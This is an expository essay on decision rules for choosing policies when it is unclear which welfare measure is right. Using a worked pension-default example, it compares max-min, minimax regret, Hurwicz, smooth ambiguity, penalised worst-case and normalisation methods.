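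Mongin and Pivato admit that this last requirement is open to doubt, since a large enough gift to everybody might reasonably change how much inequality matters. But it is useful to a designer comparing scores, because a rule that meets it, such as max-min, doesn't need the scores to have a meaningful zero. In the pension example, adding 10 to every score leaves Q with the highest minimum score, whereas it changed the choice of the designer who averaged −1/v.

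Mongin and Pivato also use the weight set to measure how egalitarian a rule is. If one set contains another, the rule with the larger set gives every policy an equal or lower value, and it favours an equal distribution whenever the other rule does. Rawls's principle, which allows all weightings, is at one end of this scale, and a rule with a single fixed weighting is at the other. They find the old quarrel between Rawls and Harsanyi rather crude in retrospect, because both overlooked the rules in between.

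Naik and Reck apply the direct argument to welfare measures. They assume that the designer prefers one policy to another exactly when the person does better under it on the measure where they are worst off. The max-min rule follows immediately because this assumption is almost the same as the rule.

The argument is also weaker when applied to measures instead of people. Someone at the bottom of a society lives that life and can complain about it. If measure A is right, nobody experiences P's score of 2 on measure B, so no one is owed equality between the two scores. The direct argument fits better when the measures belong to different stages of a life, as with Voorhoeve's artist who may become a banker, because each stage can have a claim. For a pension designer who thinks exactly one measure is right, the case for guaranteeing the worst case has to rest mainly on the argument from ignorance.

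Both of Rawls's arguments also leave the designer with ties. A policy that scored 5 on A and 9 on B would have the same floor as Q, though it is better. Comparing the second-lowest scores, a rule economists call leximin, breaks such ties but gives up continuity. Leximin ranks 5 and 9 above 5 and 5, but lowering the first policy's 5 to 4.999 reverses the ranking. The designer avoids such ties without leximin if every acceptable weighting gives each measure some minimum weight, because a gain on any measure then raises the floor.

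### Three ways to reach the lowest score

A designer can end up looking only at the lowest score on any measure without setting out to do so. Naik and Reck show that several rules lead there:

- She can start from a best guess and keep widening the range. With distance measured as the amount of weight moved from one measure to another, no two weightings are more than 1 apart, so a large enough radius takes in all of them.
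- She can accept every weighting of the relevant measures and then count every measure on her list as relevant.
- She can average with fixed weights and become extremely risk-averse.

The last of these is the least obvious. With the functions v^(1−η)/(1−η), equal weights and η = 2, P was as good as a constant score of 3.3 and R as good as 4.5. At η = 10 the figures are about 2.2 and 3.2. As η grows, they approach 2 and 3, the two policies' lowest scores.

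The limit is the same for any positive weights. If the employer gives B a weight of only 0.001, P is worth about 4.3 at η = 10, but its value also falls towards 2 as η increases. In the limit, even an employer who thinks B is almost certainly wrong judges P by B alone.

### Can one implausible measure dictate the choice?

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, argues that the max-min rule is absurd. He imagines a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull, badly paid one in New York and an excellent one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job he has to fly there, and the plane might crash. If he judges each option by its worst outcome, he must stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however much he wants the Chicago job. The same rule would stop him from ever crossing a street, because a car might hit him.

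A welfare measure can have the same effect as the plane. Suppose we add a measure C, which hardly anybody takes seriously, based only on how easy the pension form is to understand. P and R score 8 on C, and Q, which has a more complicated form, scores 1. The lowest scores are now 2 for P, 1 for Q and 3 for R. Adding C has moved Q from best to worst, so the employer must choose R.

The usual reply is that she should narrow the set of weightings she accepts. Calling C implausible is already a claim about its weight. If she accepts only weightings that give C at most 5 per cent, Q's lowest average is 4.8, and Q is the best policy again. Harsanyi's traveller can do the same. He knows that crashes are rare, so if he accepts only crash probabilities below one in a million, he may well take the job. The example counts against a rule that admits every probability, but Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem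 doesn't require such a rule.

This is a good answer to Harsanyi's example, but it is easier to give about planes, because airlines have records of crashes and no record shows how often C has been the right measure of welfare. An employer who couldn't defend a weight of 0.49 over one of 0.51 now has to defend a limit. This is sometimes much easier. Q is the best of the three policies for any limit on C below a half, and people who disagree about C's exact weight could easily agree on such a limit. But the choice can still depend on an arbitrary number, now at the edge of the set. With a best guess of 0.7 on A, she chooses P if the lowest weight she accepts is 0.38 and Q if it is 0.37.

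She might also worry about cases just outside those her guarantee covers. *Robust Robustness* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2024) shows that some guarantees fail in such cases. In one example, a seller knows only that the median buyer values a good at some amount, say $100. If she charges $100, at least half of the buyers will pay it, so she is sure of an average of at least $50 per buyer. But if the median is really $99.99, there may be no buyer who values the good at more than that, and she would sell nothing.

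Adding a few more possibilities doesn't necessarily help, because the guarantee can also collapse just outside the larger set. Ball and Kattwinkel find that the shape of the set matters more than its size. The guarantee never collapses for some common kinds of set, such as those that fix the average of a quantity that varies smoothly. It can collapse for others, including sets that fix a median or rule out some possibilities altogether.

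This problem is less serious for a fixed, finite list of welfare measures. If the true weight on A is 0.01 below the range the employer accepts, P's average is at most 0.08 below its floor. The problem is more serious when the measures on the list stand for a continuum. Suppose that a pension counts as a success if it provides an adequate income and a failure otherwise, and that the employer is unsure what income is adequate. If she rules out any threshold above $20,000 a year, a policy that pays everyone exactly $20,000 has a perfect guaranteed score, but it scores zero if the right threshold is $20,001. By contrast, the benefit of a forced switch in the earlier pension example falls smoothly as the real share of the worker's cost rises, so a small mistake about that share does little damage.

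Finally, the employer can narrow the set for the wrong reason. The set's size can reflect caution as well as ignorance, so she may drop a weighting because she has become bolder or because she dislikes the policy it leads to. She can guard against this by fixing the set before she compares the policies. If she settles on weights between 0.55 and 0.85 for measure A, P is the best policy under every one of them, so the max-min rule and the averaging rule both choose P, even if she can use lotteries.

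## Rules between averaging and the worst case

An employer who averages the pension scores with even weights risks a score of 2 or 3, while one who picks Q for its better worst case gives up a point on average. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for people who worry about both problems, but none keeps all the advantages of averages and guarantees.

### Minimax regret

A policy's regret on a measure is the gap between its score and the best score that any available policy gets on that measure. Under minimax regret, which Leonard Savage introduced in 1951, the designer picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

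min over x of max over θ of [max over y of u(y, θ) − u(x, θ)].

In the pension example, the best available scores are P's 10 on measure A and R's 9 on measure B.

| Policy | Regret on A | Regret on B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Q | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| R | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The employer therefore picks Q, as she would under max-min. She does better if she can toss a coin between P and R, which gives expected scores of 6.5 on A and 5.5 on B, each 3.5 below the best available. No lottery has a smaller largest regret, because when A and B are weighted equally, P and R each have an average regret of 3.5 and Q has one of 4.5.

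In *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, Manski (2022) shows that a designer who minimises her largest regret always randomises between two policies if each is better on some measure. Let M₁ be the first policy's largest advantage over the second, and M₂ the second's largest advantage over the first. She adopts the second with probability M₂/(M₁ + M₂), and her largest regret is M₁M₂/(M₁ + M₂). For P and R, the largest advantage of each over the other is 7, so she adopts each with probability 1/2 and her largest regret is 3.5. A designer who uses max-min does not always randomise. If both policies do worst on the same measure, she adopts the one that does better there.

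The probability can also be a share of a population. The employer could put half her workers under each policy, which would make the average regret per worker 3.5 without any coin toss. She would then have to explain to similar workers why they have different pension plans.

The main argument for minimax regret over max-min is that a measure on which every policy does badly can determine the max-min choice, even if the policies differ little on it. Suppose we add a very demanding measure, D, on which P scores 1, R scores 0.9 and Q scores 0.8. Every policy now has its lowest score on D, so an employer who uses max-min must choose P because of a difference of 0.1. No policy has a regret above 0.2 on D, so an employer who uses minimax regret still chooses Q. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) makes this argument about infrastructure, where a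 scenario can be expensive whatever the planner builds.

They also compare the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing each cost independently from between 0 and 1. The average cost is 0.343 if the planner minimises the highest cost and 0.329 if she minimises the largest regret. Minimising the average cost over the two scenarios would give 0.325, the lowest possible on this test.

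Like averaging, the regret rule considers only differences between policies on the same measure. Adding 10 to every score on B changes neither rule's choice, but it would move a max-min designer from Q to P. The regret rule also keeps the main attraction of max-min, which is that the designer needs no weights.

By minimizing her largest regret, the employer loses a ranking that stays the same when the menu changes. Suppose a consultant proposes policy S, a default so unattractive that nearly everybody opts out, which scores 16 on A and 0 on B. The best score on A is now 16, so the largest regrets are 7 for P, 11 for Q, 13 for R and 9 for S. The employer rejects S but switches from Q to P. If the consultant had instead proposed a policy that scored 0 on A and 16 on B, she would have rejected it and switched to R.

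Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is strictly the best in some scenario, somebody can always make it the minimax-regret choice by adding a suitable option to the menu. They worry that firms could manipulate public decisions this way. National Grid has used minimax regret in an annual review of which electricity network projects to start, and planners often apply the rule to climate policy.

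A new policy that the designer rejects can change her choice only if it beats every existing policy on some measure. Measuring each policy's shortfall from the median policy, instead of the best one, makes manipulation harder. But Anderson and Zachary show that, among rules that depend continuously on regrets and never reward a larger regret, only averaging is immune to changes in other options.

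With three measures, minimizing the largest regret can even lead to a cycle. Suppose three policies score (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2). If only the first two are available, the largest regret is 1 for the first and 2 for the second, so the designer picks the first. By the same reasoning, she picks the second over the third and the third over the first.

This is partly defensible, because learning about S tells the employer how much her workers stand to lose if A is right and she turns S down. But a worker's pension under Q does not get worse when a consultant suggests another option. Regret makes more sense for an official who expects to have to justify her choice afterwards than for a designer who cares only about how well off people are.

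### Weighting the best and worst cases

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested valuing a policy by giving weight α to its lowest score and 1 − α to its highest. P is then worth 10 − 8α, R is worth 9 − 6α, and Q is always worth 5. The employer therefore prefers P if α is below 1/2, R if α is between 1/2 and 2/3, and Q if α is above 2/3.

In the version called α-maxmin, she applies the same formula to the lowest and highest averages over her weight set. If she accepts weights on A from 0.3 to 0.6, P's average ranges from 4.4 to 6.8 and R's from 5.4 to 7.2, so R wins for every α.

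The rule is appealing because it lets a designer consider a policy's upside without choosing a single weighting of the measures. But she still has to choose α, and defending 0.66 over 0.67 as a degree of pessimism may be no easier than defending an exact weight.

Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024), in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*, begin with a ranking that doesn't require α. It ranks one policy at least as high as another only if its best case and its worst case are both at least as good as the other's. They show that, under some further conditions, anyone who extends this ranking to cover every pair of policies must use α-maxmin, with the same α throughout. This explains where the formula comes from but doesn't help the employer choose α. The initial ranking can't compare any two of her policies, because the highest scores put them in the order P, R, Q and the lowest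 scores put them in the order Q, R, P.

The rule also has a problem when there are more than two measures. If the designer allows every weighting, a policy that scores 10 on nine measures and 0 on the tenth is worth the same as one that scores 0 on nine and 10 on the tenth. Hedging was the best reason for abandoning averaging, but under this rule it can lower a policy's value. Suppose two policies score (10, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 0). Each is worth 10(1 − α), but a coin toss between them scores (5, 5, 0) and is worth half as much. A max-min designer would consider all three equally good.

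### Smooth ambiguity

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, let the decision maker put probabilities on probability distributions. She works out an option's expected utility under each distribution that she thinks relevant, transforms the results with an increasing function φ, and averages them using her confidence in each distribution. For welfare measures, the formula would be

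w(x) = Σ μ(ψ) φ(Σ ψ(θ) u(x, θ)),

where the outer sum runs over weightings and μ(ψ) is her confidence in the weighting ψ. If φ is concave, she dislikes policies whose average varies a lot from one weighting to another.

Suppose one expert gives A a weight of 0.3, another gives it 0.7, and the employer trusts them equally. P averages 4.4 on the first weighting and 7.6 on the second, and R averages 7.2 and 4.8. If φ(v) = −1/v, P is as good as a constant score of about 5.6, R as good as one of about 5.8, and Q as good as one of 5, so she chooses R.

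But now suppose that the only unknown is which measure is right. Each distribution then puts all its weight on one measure, so the inner sum has a single term, u(x, θ), and the formula becomes

w(x) = Σ μ(θ) φ(u(x, θ)).

This is the averaging rule with a concave function, so with even weights and φ(v) = −1/v the employer goes back to choosing Q.

Treating the experts' weightings as the things she is unsure about may not avoid this. That approach makes sense for Ellsberg's urn, because the urn contains some proportion of black balls, and an estimate of it can be right or wrong. But if exactly one welfare measure is right, the experts' weights of 0.3 and 0.7 are only two opinions about which one it is. It seems more natural to combine them into a single weight of 0.5, which brings back the averaging formula.

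The inner average has a clearer role when the employer is also unsure about facts. Suppose one policy has an even chance of scoring 8 or 2, whichever measure is right, and another scores 8 on measure A and 2 on measure B. With a logarithmic φ and even weights, the first is worth 5 and the second is worth 4. She can therefore be more cautious about the measure than about the stock market, which simple averaging wouldn't allow.

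The rule keeps many of the properties that support averaging, including a form of independence across measures. Klibanoff and colleagues stress the further advantage that it separates the decision maker's beliefs, described by μ, from her attitude to ambiguity, described by φ. In max-min, the size of the weight set can reflect either.

Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, disputes this. He imagines an urn whose contents depend on a ball drawn from a second urn, whose proportions are also unknown. Somebody who avoids ambiguous bets on the first urn would presumably avoid them on the second too. But the model requires her to assign ordinary probabilities to the second urn and maximise expected utility when betting on it. One could reply that the second urn's ball should count as part of the state of the world, like any other draw. Epstein thinks this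 would make the expected-utility assumption impossible to refute.

His objection matters more for welfare measures than for most uses of the model. Choosing a policy when only the right measure is unknown is like betting on the second urn. The model assumes that the employer has a probability for each measure, but she said she couldn't defend such probabilities.

Epstein also questions the separation of belief from attitude. Suppose the employer at first accepts any weight on A, then learns enough to narrow the range to 0.4 to 0.6. If her best single guess is a half both times, μ stays the same. Her choice can then change only if φ does, although only her information has changed.

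### Penalised worst cases

A designer who uses max-min treats every weighting inside her weight set equally and ignores every weighting outside it. With variational preferences, she considers all weightings but adds a penalty, c(ψ), to the less plausible ones:

w(x) = min over ψ of [Σ ψ(θ) u(x, θ) + c(ψ)].

The imaginary opponent who picks the weights can still move away from the employer's best guess, but doing so adds a penalty to the total. In the most common version, multiplier preferences, the penalty is λ times the relative entropy Σ ψ(θ) ln(ψ(θ)/ψ₀(θ)), where ψ is the opponent's weights and ψ₀ is the best guess. The penalty is zero at the best guess and rises as ψ moves away from it.

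Suppose the employer's best guess is even weights and λ is 5. The opponent does best against P by raising B's weight from 0.5 to about 0.83. That lowers P's average from 6 to about 3.3, but the penalty adds 1.2, so P is worth 4.5. The table gives the results for other values of λ.

| λ | P | Q | R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 6 | 5 | 6 | P or R |
| 10 | 5.2 | 5 | 5.6 | R |
| 5 | 4.5 | 5 | 5.1 | R |
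| 2 | 3.3 | 5 | 4.3 | Q |
| Close to 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 | Q |

The rules range from averaging the scores to looking only at the lowest one, and between these extremes implausible measures have little influence. Measure C, which is about how easy the pension form is to understand, made Q the worst policy under max-min when every weighting was allowed. If the employer's best guess gives C one per cent and divides the rest evenly, Q is worth 4.9 when λ is 2 and is still the best policy.

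Solving the minimisation gives −λ ln Σ ψ₀(θ) exp(−u(x, θ)/λ). This ranks policies as the weighted average of −exp(−u/λ) does, and that function is concave in u. So with a single best guess, multiplier preferences are also a form of averaging with caution. Adding 10 to every score does not change the ranking, but doubling the scores can. At λ = 5, R beats Q by 5.1 to 5, but Q beats R by 10 to 9 after the scores are doubled.

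In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to people who have several models and suspect that none is correct. They distinguish "structured" models, which have a scientific or other rationale, from "unstructured" ones, which serve only to test what happens if the structured models are wrong. The penalty on an unstructured model depends on its distance from the nearest structured one.

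The employer can do the same with her weight set. Suppose she has reasons to accept weights on A between 0.55 and 0.85. Under ordinary max-min, where λ is infinite, she chooses P, whose lowest value in that range is 6.4. A lower λ expresses more concern that the range is wrong. At λ = 10, P is worth 5.6 and she still chooses it. At λ = 5, P is worth only 4.9, so she switches to Q.

To allow for this fear, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues have to weaken certainty independence. Suppose a designer prefers one policy to another after mixing each with the same constant score. She must still prefer it if the constant changes but its share of the mixture does not. If the share changes, her preference may reverse, as it did when the scores were doubled.

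The advantage over max-min is that the choice no longer depends on a sharp boundary between acceptable and unacceptable weightings. But the employer must choose λ, and it is hard to say what a λ of 5 means. The entropy penalty also protects her if her weights are somewhat wrong, but not if she left the right measure off her list. If every weighting in her set gives a measure zero weight, the penalty for giving it any weight is infinite.

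### Guarantee first, then a best guess

All the rules so far allow a designer to accept less than the best possible guarantee in return for something else. Mishra, Patil and Pavan (2026), in *Robust Procurement*, study a rule that always keeps the best guarantee. The designer first shortlists the policies with the highest guarantee, then picks the one that does best under her best-guess model. She might do this because she only partly trusts the model, or because she needs approval from a regulator who doesn't trust it at all.

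Their application is a buyer who purchases from a single supplier and doesn't know the supplier's costs. If she relied on her model alone, she would buy less than the efficient quantity from high-cost suppliers, to make low-cost suppliers less tempted to exaggerate their costs. But if high costs are more common than she thinks, those cuts do a lot of damage. When she is unsure only about how likely different costs are, the solution under standard conditions is to add a minimum quantity to the contract, equal to what it would be efficient to buy from the highest-cost supplier. The quantities she buys from low-cost suppliers don't change.

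The second step matters only if several policies tie for the best guarantee. Pavan's *Robust Contract Design* shows that a continuum of contracts ties in procurement. In the pension example, only Q has the highest floor, 5, so the employer's best guess is never used. A policy with a floor of 4.999 would lose to Q however high its average was.

Mishra and colleagues also consider a looser shortlist of policies that achieve at least a chosen fraction of the best guarantee. If the employer accepts 60 per cent, R qualifies with its floor of 3. With a best guess of 0.4 on A, she then chooses R, which averages 6.6. This gives her best guess more influence, but she has to justify the 60 per cent, and a percentage makes sense only if the scores have a meaningful zero. For example, adding 10 to every score would raise R's floor to 87 per cent of Q's.

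A designer with no best guess can instead break ties using an ordered list of weightings over the measures, as *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (Kambhampati, 2026) proposes. She compares policies by their average under the first weighting and uses each later weighting only to break remaining ties. The first weighting puts weight only on measures on which the chosen policy does worst. With no further restrictions, this gives ordinary max-min. If every measure must have positive weight somewhere in the list, she also avoids dominated policies. If measures with lower scores must come earlier, the rule becomes leximin, which breaks ties in the lowest score by comparing the second-lowest.

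These tie-breakers can lead to different choices. Suppose one policy scores 5 on A and 8 on B, and another scores 9 on A and 5 on B. Both guarantee 5. Under leximin, the designer would choose the second because its higher score is 9, compared with 8 for the first. But if her best guess gives A a weight of 0.3 and B a weight of 0.7, the first averages 7.1 and the second 6.2, so she would choose the first under the two-step rule. She can apply leximin without forming a best guess, but she can't use it to take account of a best guess she already has.

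In procurement, the leximin version and the two-step rule can lead to very different contracts, even though both contracts have the same guarantee. Pavan shows that under leximin the buyer purchases the efficient quantity from every supplier. Under the two-step rule, she buys less than that from suppliers with intermediate costs, because she trusts her model enough to try to save on payments to lower-cost suppliers. Leximin does not always lead to efficiency, however. Kambhampati finds that in a large population, a profit-maximising firm that uses leximin to decide whether to provide a public good may hardly ever provide it unless nearly everyone values it highly.

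## Can scores on different welfare measures be compared?

An employer who averages the pension scores assumes that a point on measure A counts as much as a point on measure B. With invented scores, she can stipulate this. Real scores usually come from people's choices. If a worker's choices between policies, and between lotteries over policies, fit one set of scores, they also fit the same scores doubled, or with 6 added to each. So the employer cannot determine from the choices behind A which version of A to compare with B.

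The table shows how much the results depend on this. Each pair gives a policy's scores on A and B. The averages weight A and B equally, and the employer cannot randomise.

| Version of A | P | Q | R | Averaging | Minimax regret | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10, 2 | 5, 5 | 3, 9 | P or R | Q | Q |
| 6 added | 16, 2 | 11, 5 | 9, 9 | P or R | Q | R |
| Doubled | 20, 2 | 10, 5 | 6, 9 | P | P | R |

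Adding 6 to every A score raises every average by 3 and doesn't change the gaps between policies, so an employer who averages or minimises regret chooses as before. A max-min employer switches from Q to R. No policy now scores lower on A than on B, so only the B scores matter to her, and R has the highest. Doubling the A scores changes the result under all three rules, because P's lead over R on A grows from 7 points to 14 while R's lead on B stays at 7.

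Two measures have comparable units if it makes sense to compare the size of P's lead on A with the size of R's lead on B. They have comparable levels if it makes sense to compare how well off a worker is under P if B is right with how well off a worker is under R if A is right. Averaging and minimax regret need only comparable units. Max-min also needs comparable levels, because the worst weighting for a policy depends on which measure gives it the lower score. So does averaging after applying a concave function, such as −1/v, to the scores.

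If the employer accepts every weighting and can't randomise, max-min requires comparable levels but not comparable units, because only the order of the scores matters to her. If every score on both measures were squared, she would still choose Q, whose lowest score would be 25, against 9 for R and 4 for P. The same change would break the averaging employer's tie, since P would average 52 and R 45.

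Whether a rule should respond to levels at all is an old question about choice under unknown states of the world. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied such choices by comparing the axioms behind different rules. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) list "bonus invariance" among such axioms, which means that adding the same amount to every option's payoff in one state should not change your choice. Max-min and Hurwicz's rule both violate it. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, see little intuitive appeal in Milnor's version of the axiom.

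A max-min designer can answer that a bonus in a state makes people better off there, so she has less reason to worry about the state. This answer works for welfare measures only if their levels are comparable. Otherwise, adding 6 to A changes only the notation, and she has switched from Q to R for no reason.

Minimax regret uses only differences in scores, but the axiomatic case for applying it across welfare measures also needs the levels on different measures to overlap. The usual axioms for both max-min and minimax regret include symmetry, which makes the labels of the states (here, the measures) irrelevant. Puppe and Schlag point out that symmetry imposes no constraint between two states if every payoff in one is below every payoff in the other. The axioms then permit a designer to ignore either state completely, so they no longer single out max-min or minimax regret.

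### Measuring welfare in money

Economists often put measures on a common scale by using money. A policy's equivalent variation is the sum that, added to some baseline situation, would be exactly as good for the person as the policy. On measure θ, it is the ζ that solves

u(x, θ) = u(b + ζ, θ),

where b + ζ stands for the baseline with ζ extra dollars. The worker who acted as if leaving the default would cost her $800 provides an example. If the baseline is keeping the default, a forced switch has an equivalent variation of $500 if none of the cost is real, and −$300 if all of it is.

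For such a sum to exist, Naik and Reck require that more money makes the person better off on every measure, that small changes in money don't cause jumps in welfare, and that some sum is large enough to make up for any difference between policies. Equivalent variation calculated with a given measure then ranks policies in the same order as that measure. But $500 on one measure might be a much bigger benefit than $500 on another.

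To rule this out, they require that the person be equally well off at the baseline on every measure, and that any given sum added to the baseline bring the same gain on every measure. They prove that equivalent variation compares levels correctly across measures exactly when both conditions hold.

The conditions are plausible if the baseline is a default that the worker would have chosen anyway. She has no forms to fill in, so the measures can't differ in how they count the effort of opting out. Her savings and free evenings are the same on both measures, and an extra $100 buys her the same things. It is hard to see why she would be better off on one measure than on the other, though equality is still an assumption. A lottery player without a ticket is in a similar position if the measures differ only in how they weigh long odds, because every sum is certain.

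A bad baseline can reverse a max-min choice. Suppose the employer accepts every weighting of two measures, one that counts none of the $800 cost as real and one that counts all of it. If the baseline is keeping the default, then keeping it is worth zero on both measures and a forced switch could be worth as little as −$300, so she leaves the worker alone. She forces the switch if that is the baseline instead, because switching is then worth zero and keeping the default could be worth as little as −$500. An employer who averages the two measures with even weights forces the switch under either baseline, because switching is $100 better on average.

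The forced switch is a poor baseline because the worker has just incurred the disputed cost. If the cost is real, she is worse off than if it isn't, so the first condition fails.

The baseline should also stay the same for all comparisons. Compensating variation, a related measure, is the sum one could take from a person after a change and leave her as well off as before. If an analyst averages this sum across people and uses each current policy as the baseline for the next comparison, the resulting preferences can be circular, with policy A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024, *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*).

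The method fails at an earlier stage in cases of addiction. Suppose an addicted person would spend any extra money on a drug that, on one measure, harms her. More money then makes her worse off on that measure, so no sum may be as good for her as a successful treatment programme. A designer could try valuing the money as if she would spend it sober, but it would still be difficult to name a situation in which she is exactly as well off by the standards of her craving as by those of her sober judgement. Comparing levels is also doubtful in Naik and Reck's model of present bias, because the usual choice of zero makes the same measure lowest for every policy.

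Naik and Reck note that the common yardstick could be a mental state instead of money, provided that more of it is always better and the same conditions hold.

When welfare is measured in money, a designer who averages over measures still has to decide how quickly the value of a dollar falls as the person becomes better off. A max-min designer who accepts every weighting and does not randomise can choose the policy whose lowest equivalent variation is highest without deciding this.

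### Giving each measure an equal say

Many pairs of measures have no convincing baseline in common. Moral philosophers face the same difficulty when they average over moral theories. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) proposes rescaling the theories so that each has the same variance across options. For welfare measures, the designer would divide the scores on each measure by their standard deviation, which gives every measure a variance of 1. Doubling all the scores on A beforehand would not change the rescaled scores.

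In the pension example, the standard deviation is 2.94 on A and 2.87 on B. Dividing the scores by these figures makes P's lead over R 2.38 on A and R's lead over P 2.44 on B. With even weights, R now ranks above P instead of tying with it.

A more familiar way to give equally probable theories equal influence on decisions is to set each theory's best option at 1 and its worst at 0, as Voorhoeve does with the outlooks of the artist and the banker. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think this gives too much influence to theories that sort nearly everything into two classes. They imagine Sophie, who has 1 per cent credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying, and 99 per cent in a utilitarian theory whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. If both theories' worst options are set at 0, lying is as wrong on the first theory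 as creating all that agony is on the second. Sophie must therefore tell the truth, even if her credence in the first theory is only a millionth of 1 per cent.

Variance takes account of all the options, not only the extremes, and there are two main arguments for giving every theory equal variance. The first starts from a theory that scores every option the same and so has no influence. With n options, a theory's scores can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space. The straight-line distance from that point to the nearest theory without influence is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal variance puts all theories equally far from having no influence. The second argument borrows the idea of voting power, which here means how much the expected decision improves, by a theory's own standard, when that theory's probability rises very slightly. Under assumptions that represent near-total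 ignorance about the other theories and the options, this improvement is the same for every theory only if their variances are equal.

Neither argument is decisive. With other notions of distance, the first argument supports equalising the range or the average distance from the median. If only the chance of changing the decision matters, and not the size of the improvement, the second argument supports equalising the average gap between pairs of options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer variance because it is the only method that both arguments can support.

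The rescaling depends heavily on which options the designer includes. Suppose a consultant proposes policy T, a version of P with a much longer form, which scores 6 on A and 0 on B. T is worse than P on both measures, so nobody should adopt it. But adding it lowers the standard deviation on A to 2.55 and raises that on B to 3.39. P now leads R by 2.75 standard deviations on A, and R leads P by 2.06 on B, so the employer switches from R to P. Even under minimax regret, adding a policy that is worse than another on both measures would not change her choice.

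If the designer rescales separately for each decision, she can also go round in a circle. With two options, every such method gives the better option on each measure the same lead over the worse one, so she is really counting the weight on each side. Suppose three measures, with weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, rank three policies as follows:

| Weight | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Third | Second | First |
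| 0.3 | First | Third | Second |
| 0.3 | Second | First | Third |

She prefers the second policy to the first and the third to the second, each supported by 0.7 of the weight. But she also prefers the first to the third, supported by 0.6 of the weight.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend rescaling once, over all the decisions a person might face. Some decisions can then matter more than others on a given measure, which isn't possible when scores are rescaled separately for each decision. They weight each option by how likely the person would have thought it before she had any evidence. This is hard to apply, which they accept because they want a standard for what is right rather than a practical procedure. An employer who couldn't defend probabilities for two welfare measures is unlikely to find it easier to defend them for every policy she might ever consider.

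Other ways of rescaling won't remove the dependence on options. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about work with the same three philosophers, reports that any method that respects unanimity depends on irrelevant alternatives, unless one theory alone determines the result.

Unlike people, measures have no interests, so it is also unclear why they deserve an equal say. Some measures may imply that more is at stake than others do. In the earlier example, forcing the worker to switch makes her $500 better off on one measure and $300 worse off on the other. With even weights, the money comparison favours the switch. If the employer instead gives the two measures equal variance across these two options, the gain and the loss become the same size and the employer is indifferent. Where the conditions for comparing sums of money hold, equal variance discards information the employer has.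 Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. They also suggest using it to limit the influence of fanatical theories, or as a fallback where no true comparison exists.

Scaling the measures to equal variance is a better fallback for averaging than for max-min, because it fixes their units but not their levels, which max-min compares. The designer could also set each measure's mean to zero, but she would then be assuming that the average policy is equally good on every measure. The goal of giving the measures equal influence doesn't justify that assumption.

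### If no comparison means anything

A sceptic would say that all these methods invent an answer, because no worker ever chooses between "P, and A is right" and "R, and B is right". *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) discusses a parallel objection, that theories equating well-being with getting what one prefers cannot make sense of comparisons between people. One reply, which goes back to Harsanyi, appeals to extended preferences, which rank situations together with the preferences one would have in them.

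Voorhoeve's example of Paul, an artist, shows the difficulty with this reply. Paul rates his present life at 0.8 and the life of a successful banker at 0.3, but if he became a banker he would rate that life at 1. Going to business school to become a banker therefore raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1 if we judge each life by the preferences he has while living it, but lowers it to 0.3 if we judge both lives by his present preferences. Averaging his preferences according to how long he holds them doesn't help either. If he had been an artist for thirty years and a banker for ten, evening classes in art appreciation would count as good for him even if he now saw no value in them.

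The sceptic has a strong case here, because Paul's two outlooks rest on different values and neither supplies a neutral scale. The case is much weaker for the pension default, where the measures disagree about a single cost and little else. Complete scepticism is hard to believe when the stakes are very unequal. If a policy would leave a worker destitute in old age on measure A, and its only advantage on B is ten minutes less paperwork, the employer can reject it without an exact exchange rate between the measures.

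A designer who accepts complete scepticism can still use dominance, which compares policies on one measure at a time, but none of P, Q and R dominates another. She could also use a weighted vote, in which each policy's support is the total weight of the measures on which it scores higher. With two measures, the policy that scores higher on the heavier measure wins, however small its lead. With three or more, the vote can go in a circle, as in the table above.

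Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey defend a related method for comparing people, which uses the median compensating variation rather than the average. A change from the status quo passes if the median person doesn't lose, so the planner need not compare how strongly people feel. However, the resulting ranking of policies violates the unanimity condition from which Harsanyi derived weighted averages. They justify the median by a different unanimity condition, which concerns how often society should choose each option.

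Splitting B into two versions can change the result of a vote, just as it can change the result under equal weights, unless the designer divides B's weight between them. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves that every plausible rule that doesn't use probabilities has a problem of this kind. His argument is about states of the world, but it also applies to measures whose levels can be compared.

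Suppose one policy scores (2, 1) on two measures and another scores (1, 2). With no reason to favour either measure, the policies seem equally good. If splitting the second measure into two identical ones changes nothing, then (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2) are also equally good. A policy that scores (2, 2, 1) is as good as (1, 2, 2), because swapping the first and third measures turns one into the other. So (2, 2, 1) is no better than (2, 1, 1), although it is better on one measure and worse on none. Max-min stays consistent only by accepting this result, since the lowest score of every policy here is 1.

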